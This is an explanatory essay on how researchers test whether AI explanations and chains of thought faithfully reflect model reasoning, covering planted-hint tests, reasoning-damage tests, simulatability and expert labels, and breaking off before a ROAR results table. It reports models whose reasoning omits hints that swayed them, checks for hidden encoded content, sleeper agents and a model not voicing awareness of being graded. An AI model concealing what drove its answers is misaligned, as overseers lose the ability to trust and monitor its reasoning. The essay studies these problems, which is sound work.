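# Testing AI explanations without ground truth for the model's reasoning, and what it costs to retrain models to supply it

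## Why there is no answer key for a model's reasoning

An explanation of an AI model's output is an account of why the model produced it, such as why it refused a loan, labelled a news claim false or read a handwritten digit as a 3. People want these accounts because most current models are neural networks, whose decision rules nobody writes by hand. A training program adjusts a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the outputs fit a set of examples, and the resulting rule is spread across those numbers. Researchers have many methods for producing explanations, but checking whether an explanation is true is harder because it requires independent knowledge of what the output depended on. That knowledge is called ground truth for the model's reasoning, and nobody has it for an ordinary trained network.

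*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares three forms of explanation on one fact-checking case. The first, feature attribution, scores each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) for its importance to the output. In Sun's case, the top-scoring words could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Some attribution methods delete or mask each word and measure how much the output changes. Others compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the input changes slightly. A well-known method called LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single input. The other two forms are prose. A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it gave an answer. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Because this text is part of the model's input when it generates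 the answer, it can shape the answer, unlike a justification written afterwards, but it may not include everything that did.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two meanings of a good explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a second network might be trained on human-written justifications to justify a first network's decisions. Its justifications will sound human, but nothing in its training ties them to what the first network did. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation persuasive, and takes it for the model's real reasoning.

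An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model's reasoning. This system would score well in a study that measures only how well people perform when given an explanation.

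### Labels, human reasons and weights

Ordinary machine learning has an answer key, the correct label for each example. These labels record only outcomes, so a model can keep getting the right answers without reasoning correctly. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes a case that Caruana and colleagues published in 2015, in which a system trained on hospital records learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The records did contain that pattern, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. The developers caught the mistake because this system consisted of readable rules, and they decided against using the more accurate neural networks. In one of Ross's own experiments, a digit classifier scored 99.6% on training images while relying on a grey patch in the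 corner that revealed the digit, but only 55% on images where the patch no longer matched the digit.

Human rationales record why a person would choose a label, which may not be why the model chose it. Annotators can mark the words in a film review that justify calling it hostile, and a researcher can compare those words with the ones an attribution method picks out. But if the model calls the review favourable, the marked words support the opposite answer and cannot explain the model's error. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement or human labels to test faithfulness, since both push the test towards measuring plausibility. They add that people could not supply the right labels anyway, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

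That leaves the weights, which provide a full record in one sense, because anyone who has them and the input can rerun the computation exactly. Anyone can download, inspect and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 or Alibaba's Qwen3. With an API-only model, such as Anthropic's Claude, outsiders can only send inputs to the owner's servers and read the outputs.

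Even full access to a model is of limited help, because the model computes with multiplications and additions, while an explanation is in terms of words, patches or incomes. Somebody has to translate between the two, and the translation is itself an explanation that could be wrong. Ross's digit classifier, in which 784 pixels feed 50 units, then 30 more, then 10 outputs, has 41,090 parameters, and none of them is labelled "reads the grey patch". The smallest Llama 3.1 model has about eight billion. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that nobody knows which of a network's decisions correspond to human-readable concepts. They give the same warning about models that their designers call inherently interpretable. Attention weights, the numbers that set how much a network draws on each word, were treated as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

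### Two loan classifiers

As a simple example of the problem, suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers. Five hundred earned more than £40,000, and all lived in the northern postcode. The other 500 earned less, and all lived in the south. In the first group, 450 repaid, and in the second, 100 did.

Two classifiers learn from these records. One approves anyone earning over £40,000, and the other approves anyone in the northern postcode. Both approve the first group and refuse the second, so they are right about the same 850 people out of 1,000 (450 repayers and 400 defaulters) and wrong about the same 150. Fresh test data from the same town will not distinguish them, because the same people meet both criteria there too.

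A northern applicant on £52,000 gets a loan, and the explanation given is "income". That is correct only if the first classifier made the decision. A loan officer would find the explanation equally sensible either way, and the 1,000 records contain no evidence of which classifier it was.

New inputs can distinguish the two classifiers. If the applicant's income drops to £24,000 and the postcode stays the same, the first classifier switches to a refusal while the second still approves. But one such test isn't enough to identify a classifier's rule. With two yes/no facts there are four possible kinds of applicant, and the records show the decision for only two of them. The other two can each go either way, so four different rules fit the records perfectly.

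| Applicant | Income only | Postcode only | Both required | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, north | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| Low income, south | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| High income, south | approve | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Low income, north | refuse | approve | refuse | approve |

The £24,000 test corresponds to the bottom row. A refusal there rules out "postcode only" and "either suffices", but leaves "both required" and "income only" as possibilities. Identifying a single rule requires the third row as well.

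Real applications have more than two fields. With ten yes/no fields there are 1,024 possible applicants. If a tester tries 1,000 of them, each of the remaining 24 could be accepted or rejected, so about 16.8 million rules (2 to the power 24) still fit everything observed. Most of these rules are bizarre, and it's reasonable to bet on a simple one, but that bet rests on an assumption about what networks tend to learn. Once income is an amount in pounds and the form has a box for free text, nobody can try anything close to all the inputs.

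Even testing a classifier on every possible applicant would not reveal all the steps in its computation. A third classifier could look up the postcode first, then apply the same £40,000 income threshold whichever postcode it finds. It would make the same decision as the income classifier for every applicant, despite the extra step. Whether "income" is a complete explanation of this third classifier depends on what an explanation is supposed to report. It names everything the output depends on but omits the postcode lookup, which is one of the steps.

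Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature on testing explanations relies, usually implicitly, on what they call the Model Assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This assumption is false for the lender's two classifiers, which make the same decisions on its records but use different information. A test based on the assumption would count an explanation method as unfaithful if it gave "income" for one classifier and "postcode" for the other, even though a method would have to give those different answers to be right about both.

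Ross ran a real version of the lender's problem, using images of five by five pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all matched and the three top-middle pixels all differed; in the other, neither was true. Either rule alone sorts the images perfectly. The network learned the corner rule every time Ross restarted training. When Ross added a training penalty for responding to the corners, the network learned the top-middle rule instead. Applying the penalty to about 1,000 images, 5% of the dataset, was enough to cause the switch, and 50 images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

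Ross identified the rule in use with two feature attribution methods, gradients and LIME, which agreed with each other. Their agreement is decent evidence because only two rules were available, but the reliability of such methods is itself in question. Ross also found that between the penalty settings that produced one pure rule or the other, there was a wide range at which the network used a hybrid of both. For such a network, the explanation "the corners" is neither right nor wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg asked for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no for a related reason. They argued that any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of the computation, so some input will always expose a gap.

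### A key for one model at one moment

Suppose the lender establishes that its classifier uses income. That finding applies only to this classifier, since another bank's classifier trained on the same records may use postcode instead. The finding may also stop being true when the lender updates the model. Lenders do this by fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning on a few hundred new borrowers from a town where rich and poor share postcodes could change the rule the classifier uses.

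Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, ran into this problem when they tried to train language models to explain their answers more faithfully. Their method inserts a phrase into a question and checks whether the answer changes. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is inserted, the model answers that Jordan wants to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy. If the insertion had not changed the answer, a faithful explanation should leave it out.

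Whether "secretly" changes the answer depends on the model. An edit that sways one model may not affect another, so Cheah and colleagues had to build a separate set of test cases for each pairing of model and dataset. During training, they recomputed the answer key at every step, because each step altered the model and could alter what swayed it. They describe faithfulness as having "no static ground truth". The recomputed key shows only whether one inserted phrase made a difference, not what led the model to its original answer about Jordan. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat observable influence as a stand-in for the internal computation, which they cannot see.

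### Marking explanations and marking metrics

Ground truth has two uses in this field, which are easily confused. The direct use is to grade an explanation. Ross joined two unrelated datasets, flower measurements and breast cancer records, so that a network could predict the label from either. Removing the four flower measurements from the test data cut accuracy from 92% to 81%, so the network must have relied on them to some extent. Gradient explanations pointed to the flower measurements, but LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the cancer records. We can therefore grade LIME's explanation lower for leaving out the flower measurements.

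Researchers can also use a model whose reasoning is known to test a faithfulness metric, a procedure meant to give higher scores to more faithful explanations. They rely on these metrics because they rarely have anything like the flower measurements to go on, but a metric may itself be bad. To check one, they write a faithful and an unfaithful explanation of the known model's reasoning and see which scores higher. The share of such pairs that the metric puts in the right order is its diagnosticity. Suppose the metric is a rating by loan officers. They would presumably prefer "income" to "postcode" for both of the lender's classifiers, which is the right order for one and the wrong order for the other, so the metric's diagnosticity would be 50%, no better than chance. Sun calls this kind of check meta-evaluation and applies it to metrics for chains of thought. Without it, researchers can't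 tell whether a low score is the fault of the explanation or the metric.

### What Anthropic's system cards report

Companies that build the largest models face the same gap. In its *System Card* (September 2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes how it tested the model, Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Its best earlier tests had depended on subtle kinds of misbehaviour that recent models no longer regularly showed, so the results were no longer meaningful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) quote this statement in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and call the underlying difficulty a "vanishing signal problem", because tests that work by catching failures provide less information as models improve. They propose instead measuring simulatability, meaning how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's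 answers to related questions.

Anthropic still expected Sonnet 4.5's reasoning text to be faithful enough to be useful for safety work. Staff had reviewed a significant subset of transcripts from late in training and found none where the reasoning was clearly misleading about what the model did next. This kind of review would expose a model that wrote one plan and carried out another, but it would not catch the lender's second classifier. If that classifier could write "income is high, so approve" before approving each northern applicant, its text would match its decision every time.

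Anthropic's later system cards covered related questions. In the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, from October 2025, the company cautioned that it is uncertain how far the visible reasoning reflects the model's process. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has no section on reasoning faithfulness, but it describes an experiment on whether the reasoning text carries hidden content, such as information encoded in the choice between bulleted and numbered lists. Anthropic took 11,000 mathematics transcripts from the model and fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase by an older Claude model, which would have erased most such codes. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics competition, so the useful content of the text is very likely readable by people, at least in mathematics. The experiment did not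 test whether the text gives the real reasons for an answer. Because it was resource-intensive, Anthropic ran it on a pre-final snapshot of the model rather than the released version.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has a section on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is roughly how much an overseer can detect by reading the reasoning text. Its summary describes that text as denser and harder to interpret than in earlier models, and reports that the model did not always put its awareness of being graded into words. Anthropic looked for this unspoken awareness by monitoring the network's internal activity. An earlier forum post about another 2026 model, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, similarly complained that monitoring the chain of thought misses any reasoning the model doesn't write out. Anthropic's *System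 Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists no section on faithfulness or monitorability, but its summary mentions that in interviews about its own circumstances the model often remarks that it cannot introspect reliably.

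## Tests that leave the model unchanged

Most published tests of faithfulness involve no retraining. A tester runs the model, changes one thing in the question or the reasoning text, runs the model again and compares the answers. If the answer changes, it depended on whatever the tester altered. The tester can then check whether the explanation agrees with this small piece of ground truth. How much the tester can conclude varies a lot from test to test.

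### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known of these tests in 2023. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate it with a toy question that asks whether 3! equals (A) 3 or (B) 6. Given only the question, the model multiplies 1, 2 and 3 and picks (B). When the prompt also suggests that the answer is (A), the model writes that 3! = 3 and picks (A). The reasoning is incomplete because it never mentions the suggestion, which changed the answer.

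Later studies applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Chen and colleagues tested two in 2025. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

Young then ran a larger version on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, one claimed that the model had picked this answer in an earlier conversation, and one presented the answer as stolen from the answer key. The five hints that added text to the prompt made models switch to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of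 those cases. Across models, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across hints, it was lowest for the earlier-conversation hint (35.5%) and highest for the stolen answer key (79.4%).

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost double its score from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a more generous judge could explain the gap. Results from hint tests depend partly on the scoring method. Young also scored the same 10,276 cases by searching for keywords such as "professor" and sending only the texts without a match to a panel of three language models. The overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by this method and seventh by Claude's scoring. A passing mention of the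 professor counts as a match in a keyword search, whereas Claude was instructed to check whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

The measured rate of acknowledgment also depends on which text the tester checks. Keyword matching alone found acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but it may simply arise because final answers are short and rarely describe how the model reached them.

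When the answer switches and the reasoning omits the hint, the tester can fairly conclude that the reasoning is incomplete. However, a model whose answers vary among four options will sometimes give the hinted one by chance. Young reduced this problem by turning off random sampling. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that a model may not recognise the hint as an influence, in which case its text shouldn't be expected to report one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That depends on how much a faithful explanation may leave out, since a text might describe real steps towards the answer but omit what started them.

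A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because reasoning that correctly mentions the professor's influence could still be invented in every other respect. The test also can't score cases where the model ignores the hint, which is the "vanishing signal" problem that Mayne and colleagues raised. Each model's rate covers only the questions on which hints swayed that model, so a ranking compares models on different sets of questions.

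### Damage to the chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning text without changing the question. They wanted to know whether the text affects the answer or the model would have given the same answer anyway. They mainly tested an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

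In one question, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what percentage of the whole population has at least four. In its reasoning, it multiplied the two figures and reached the right answer, 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues then changed the 24% in the reasoning to 20% and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so the written reasoning evidently affected the answer in this case.

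They altered the text in four ways:

| Alteration | What a result would suggest | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short and demand an answer | If the answer stays the same, the missing text made no difference | The reasoning changed the answer over 60% of the time on algebra problems, but under 10% on three sets of science questions |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring the text | Much the same ranking of tasks as for cutting |
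| Paraphrase the reasoning | If accuracy falls, the exact wording may carry hidden information | Accuracy barely changed |
| Replace the reasoning with rows of dots | If accuracy rises above that of answering directly, the model benefits from extra computation that the text doesn't reveal | No gain |

The last two results are evidence against two specific kinds of unfaithfulness, at least in that 2023 model. The first two need more interpretation. When the answer stays the same after the reasoning is damaged, Lanham and colleagues call the reasoning post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the conclusion was settled. They add that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning which affects the answer can be unfaithful. For example, a model might answer an easy question without relying on its written reasoning and still explain accurately why the answer is true.

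Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model that ignores an inserted mistake may be going back to the question, which still contains the right numbers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether the model needs its reasoning text from whether a wrong text constrains what the model writes next. A model could answer the television question correctly without any reasoning text and still follow a wrong calculation if one appeared there.

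Lanham and colleagues also used a measure that takes less compute, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. By this measure, a 13-billion-parameter model relied on its reasoning more than the 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of the eight tasks, which suggested that bigger models are less faithful. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a similar pattern in some openly available models but questioned whether it showed unfaithfulness. A weak model that always picks (A) gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it would look completely unfaithful when it is just bad at the task.

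They corrected for this by shuffling the answer options and dividing the score by how often the model kept the same letter. A model that always picks (A) then scores 1.0/1.0 = 1. A capable model that gives the same answer 90% of the time with and without reasoning scores higher. If it chooses among four options by their content, it will keep its letter after only about a quarter of shuffles, so it scores 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. After this correction, the weak models no longer looked especially unfaithful, but the scores now tracked accuracy closely (an R² of 0.74, against 0.025 before, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit). Some of that correlation may be built into the correction, since it raises the score of any model that reads the options. Either way, it's hard to accept a measure of unfaithfulness that rises so closely with accuracy.

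Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the influence of reasoning text without damaging it. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, let it finish 50 times from there, and recorded the proportion of runs that reached its original answer. A step's advantage is the change in that proportion from just before the step to just after it. In one geometry problem, a step about a possible error in the placement of a point raised the proportion from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42. An earlier, similar-looking step about a possible error in the problem set-up had no effect.

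A step can have an advantage of zero and still be necessary. If the model would reach the same intermediate result every time it restarted, the step doesn't change the forecast, even though the answer depends on it.

Du and colleagues also used this measure to test the effect of a planted hint. They gave a small Qwen model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a hint about the right verdict. At least one step clearly moved the probability of the final answer in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% of responses with it. The hint had mostly settled the answer before the reasoning began. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a compatible result from Mirtaheri and Belkin. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning predicted hint use as well as a language model that read the whole text. So hint tests may examine models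 in an unusual state, in which the reasoning affects the answer less than it normally does.

Most of these tests require inserting text into a model's reasoning and having the model continue from there, which outsiders may not be able to do if they can only access the model through an API.

### Counterfactual edits to the input

Parcalabescu and Frank describe a test by Atanasova and colleagues (2023) that edits the content of the question instead of adding an artificial hint that pushes the model towards one answer. A helper model inserts a word or phrase that changes the main model's answer, and the tester checks whether the new explanation mentions the insertion. Cheah and colleagues' example of Jordan "secretly" finishing a coworker's report is a test of this kind.

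The inference is the same as for hints, but it has an extra weakness, which Atanasova and colleagues acknowledged. An inserted word can redirect the model to a different part of the input, which then determines the answer. Suppose "secretly" makes the model pay more attention to the fact that the report belongs to a colleague. An explanation that mentions only the colleague would fail the test, even though it names the fact the model was using. Checking for an exact word also fails explanations that use a synonym and passes any explanation that copies the whole question.

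*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) introduced a finer version, the correlational counterfactual test, which measures how far an edit shifts the model's probabilities, even if the top answer stays the same. Explanations score well only if they mention influential edits more often than unimportant ones, so copying out the question earns no credit.

Other tests start from the explanation and check whether the answer depends on it. If a model names certain words as the reason for its prediction, removing them should stop it from making that prediction. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) applied checks like this and found that the most faithful kind of explanation differed between models. On the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, counterfactual explanations were the most faithful for Llama 2, feature attributions for Mistral and redactions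 for Falcon 40B.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a more questionable variant. The tester minimally edits the model's explanation so that it supports a different answer, then gives the model the edited version and the original question in a new session. If the model changes its answer to match, the original explanation counts as faithful. But a model that follows any explanation it is given would pass every time, even when its original explanation was made up.

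### Simulatability

All of these tests look for a particular omission or dependence. Mayne and colleagues instead measure how much an explanation improves a reader's predictions of the model's other answers. If the explanation describes the model's decision criteria, those predictions should get better.

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. The question might be whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease.
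2. The tester picks a similar question, such as a patient who differs only in age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question, the answer and the new question, and predicts what the first model will answer. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The difference between the predictor's accuracy with the explanation and without it is the simulatability gain. If predictors already do well without explanations, there is little room for improvement, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the most it could have been:

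**Normalized Simulatability Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)**

Suppose predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them. The gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the normalized gain is 0.30. A normalized gain of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they left accuracy unchanged, and a negative value means they made prediction worse. Over 1,000 predictions, errors fall from 300 to 210. This fall of 90 is a net figure, so the explanations could have corrected 120 errors and caused 30 new ones.

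Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets covering health, employment, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. They averaged the results over five predictor models. They used only variations that were already in the data and differed from the original in at most two features, because earlier researchers had often created their own, some of them medically absurd.

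Every model's explanations helped, with normalized gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, which correspond to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Averaged across models, the normalized gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. No explanation could raise it to 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the maximum for Qwen3-32B at 77.8%. Its actual gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

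Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors mispredicted the new answer after reading them. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it carried straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Such explanations did not mostly involve sensitive characteristics, though. In the income dataset, the risk of a misleading explanation rose when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age.

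Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor, whoever wrote it, by swapping in explanations from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage looks real but small. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the borrowed ones. Across the five families, borrowed explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the computation they were explaining. Most of the gain therefore comes from something other than a model's access to its own computation.

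Using realistic questions also has a drawback, which the two loan classifiers illustrate. In the lender's records, income and postcode always change together, so the explanations "income" and "postcode" lead to the same predictions and get the same score. Features in real datasets are less perfectly correlated, but the more closely two features are correlated, the harder it is to tell them apart with a test built from natural cases.

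### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another without examining the process inside the model. A model could produce its answers by one internal process and its explanations by another, and training could have made the two agree. Parcalabescu and Frank mention "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that could look consistent. In their view, passing consistency tests is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

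They also ran the published tests side by side on 11 openly available models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. These are some of the results on a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each figure is the percentage of examples that the test counted as faithful.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | 1 | 38 | 100 |
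| Counterfactual edit | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| Reasoning cut short | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Mistake inserted | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Reasoning paraphrased | 47 | 71 | 100 |

GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, scores either 0 or 100 on four of the five tests because its answers stay the same whatever the test changes. It comes out as perfectly faithful on tests that count an unchanged answer as faithful, such as those using hints and paraphrases, and as perfectly unfaithful on tests that count one as unfaithful. Which of the two versions of Llama 2 scores as more faithful also depends on the test.

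Because the tests disagree, they can't all be measuring the same thing, but some may still be useful. Lanham and colleagues designed theirs to rule out different kinds of failure, and a model can have one kind without another. To work out which tests are reliable, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness is already known, and some of the studies in later sections provide them.

The objection is strongest when a model passes a test. We can learn more from a failure than Parcalabescu and Frank's label, "self-consistency", suggests. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer, an explanation that the word made no difference is false, whatever happened inside the model. Their alternative, CC-SHAP, goes somewhat deeper by estimating how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then comparing the two patterns. They still classify it as a measure of self-consistency,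 because a model could draw on the same words in both cases but use them differently.

Mayne and colleagues' work suggests the reply that people want predictive value from an explanation. An applicant who is told they were refused because of their income wants to know whether a higher income would lead to approval. If the explanation lets them predict that correctly, they don't need a diagram of the network. I think the reply succeeds for questions like this, about cases similar to the ones in the test.

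 It stops working when someone needs to know about cases unlike those, or about the process itself.

Suppose a classifier bases its decisions on income for all but one in 10,000 applicants, whom it refuses because of an odd phrase in the free-text box. The explanation "income" would predict almost every decision correctly. A test with 1,000 randomly chosen applicants has about a 90% chance of containing no exception, and a single exception would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their metric measures the average case, which may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also tested models with no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, and they leave open how the results would carry over to models with such an incentive.

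Prediction tests also can't reveal steps that never affect the output. The lender's third classifier does a redundant postcode lookup, so "income" predicts its decisions perfectly but would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the system consults postcodes at all. An engineer repairing a model similarly needs to know its mechanism, since two mechanisms with identical outputs today may respond differently to the same repair.

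### Expert-labelled reasoning

Experts can also read the reasoning and judge whether it is faithful. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,000 chains of thought from four language models, on questions of logic, mathematics, biology and commonly misunderstood facts. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, and for the unfaithful ones recorded a reason and the steps at fault. Shen and colleagues present these labels as ground truth for testing automatic detectors.

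The experts labelled 790 of the chains that led to correct answers and found 185 of them unfaithful. They also labelled 393 that led to wrong answers and found 204 unfaithful. Separating correctness from faithfulness is sensible, because a chain can faithfully set out bad reasoning. The two experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 100 is perfect) from 81.0 to 97.2 depending on the subject. However, this was measured after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve.

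The experts' high agreement shows that they applied the same standard, but that standard may not track what happened in the model. They saw only the question, the written reasoning and the answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the internal reasoning is unobservable, and they assume that unfaithfulness leaves visible traces, such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals and one-sided treatment of the options. Skipped steps were the most common sign, at about 24% of the total.

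In one of their examples, the model is asked what "coma" originally stood for. It traces the word to the Greek for deep sleep, concludes that it never stood for any phrase, and picks the correct option. The experts marked the reasoning unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation. Even if they were right about the flaw, the reasoning could still be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, because a model that skips a step in its computation may leave the same gap in its written reasoning. In another example, the recorded reason is that the model "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", which is a guess about the order of events inside a network that the experts never observed.

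An expert reading an explanation can see that two steps contradict each other, or that the text argues for one option but the model chooses another, in which case the text can't fully explain the answer. But if the lender's two classifiers both produced the sentence "income is high, so approve", the expert would have to give both sentences the same label, and one label would be wrong.

Du and colleagues tested part of this directly by asking whether language models could read a response and pick out the steps that had moved the probability of the answer. The best untrained model scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on responses with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on responses with correct ones. The study didn't include human experts, who might do better. Still, whether reasoning is post-hoc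 depends on whether its steps moved the answer, and the text seems to carry little information about that.

FaithCoT-Bench compares 11 detection methods with the expert labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of unfaithful chains a method finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Language models acting as judges generally did best. On logic questions answered by Llama 3.1, one such judge scored 77.7, while a method that inserts mistakes into the reasoning scored 47.9. But the judge's prompt contains the same definitions of unfaithfulness that the experts used, and the judge reads the same text, which makes it easier to reproduce the experts' opinions. Inserting mistakes produces evidence about what the model's answer depends on, so where the results conflict with the labels, the labels may be wrong.

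The judges did worse on the stronger models. On the questions about common misconceptions, the same judge scored 76.1 for Qwen2.5-7B but about 50 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shen and colleagues conclude that better models write more deceptively plausible reasoning. The explanation could equally be that fluent text has fewer visible flaws, which gives both experts and judges less evidence. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the labels with the models' internal computation, which Shen and colleagues list as future work.

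## Classifiers retrained with features removed or shortcuts added

Two feature attribution methods can rank the words or pixels behind one prediction quite differently, and it is impossible to tell from the rankings alone which is right. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would be full agreement).

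Several years before hint tests on language models, researchers tried to settle such disagreements by retraining image and text classifiers. Some trained a new model without the features that an explanation ranked highest. Others planted a rule in the training data so that they would know what the model relied on.

### Remove and retrain (ROAR)

The low-compute way to test an attribution is to delete the top-ranked pixels, run the same model on the altered images and measure how far its accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the model was never trained on images with pixels missing, so its accuracy might fall because the input is unfamiliar, even if the deleted pixels didn't matter.

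They measured this effect using ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and ImageNet, a collection with about 1.28 million training photographs. The classifier was right 76.68% of the time on intact photographs, but only 0.5% of the time when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a uniform colour. Classifiers trained from scratch on photographs with 90% of the pixels replaced were right 63.53% of the time. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the pictures, and most of the original classifier's drop in accuracy came from unfamiliar input.

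Their alternative, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, works like this:

1. Train a classifier and use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from random starting weights on the damaged training images, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
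5. Do all of this again with a random ranking. A good attribution method should make accuracy fall faster than random deletion does.

Training is partly random, so Hooker and colleagues trained five classifiers at each deletion level. With five levels, testing whether one method beats the random ranking on one dataset takes 50 training runs, 25 for the method and 25 for the random ranking. Each further method adds 25. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and variants on three datasets, and also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and deletes the rest. The total was 18 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 540 modified datasets and, at five classifiers each, 2,700 training runs.

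The table gives some of the ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels deleted. Lower accuracy counts as better because it suggests the method found the pixels that mattered.

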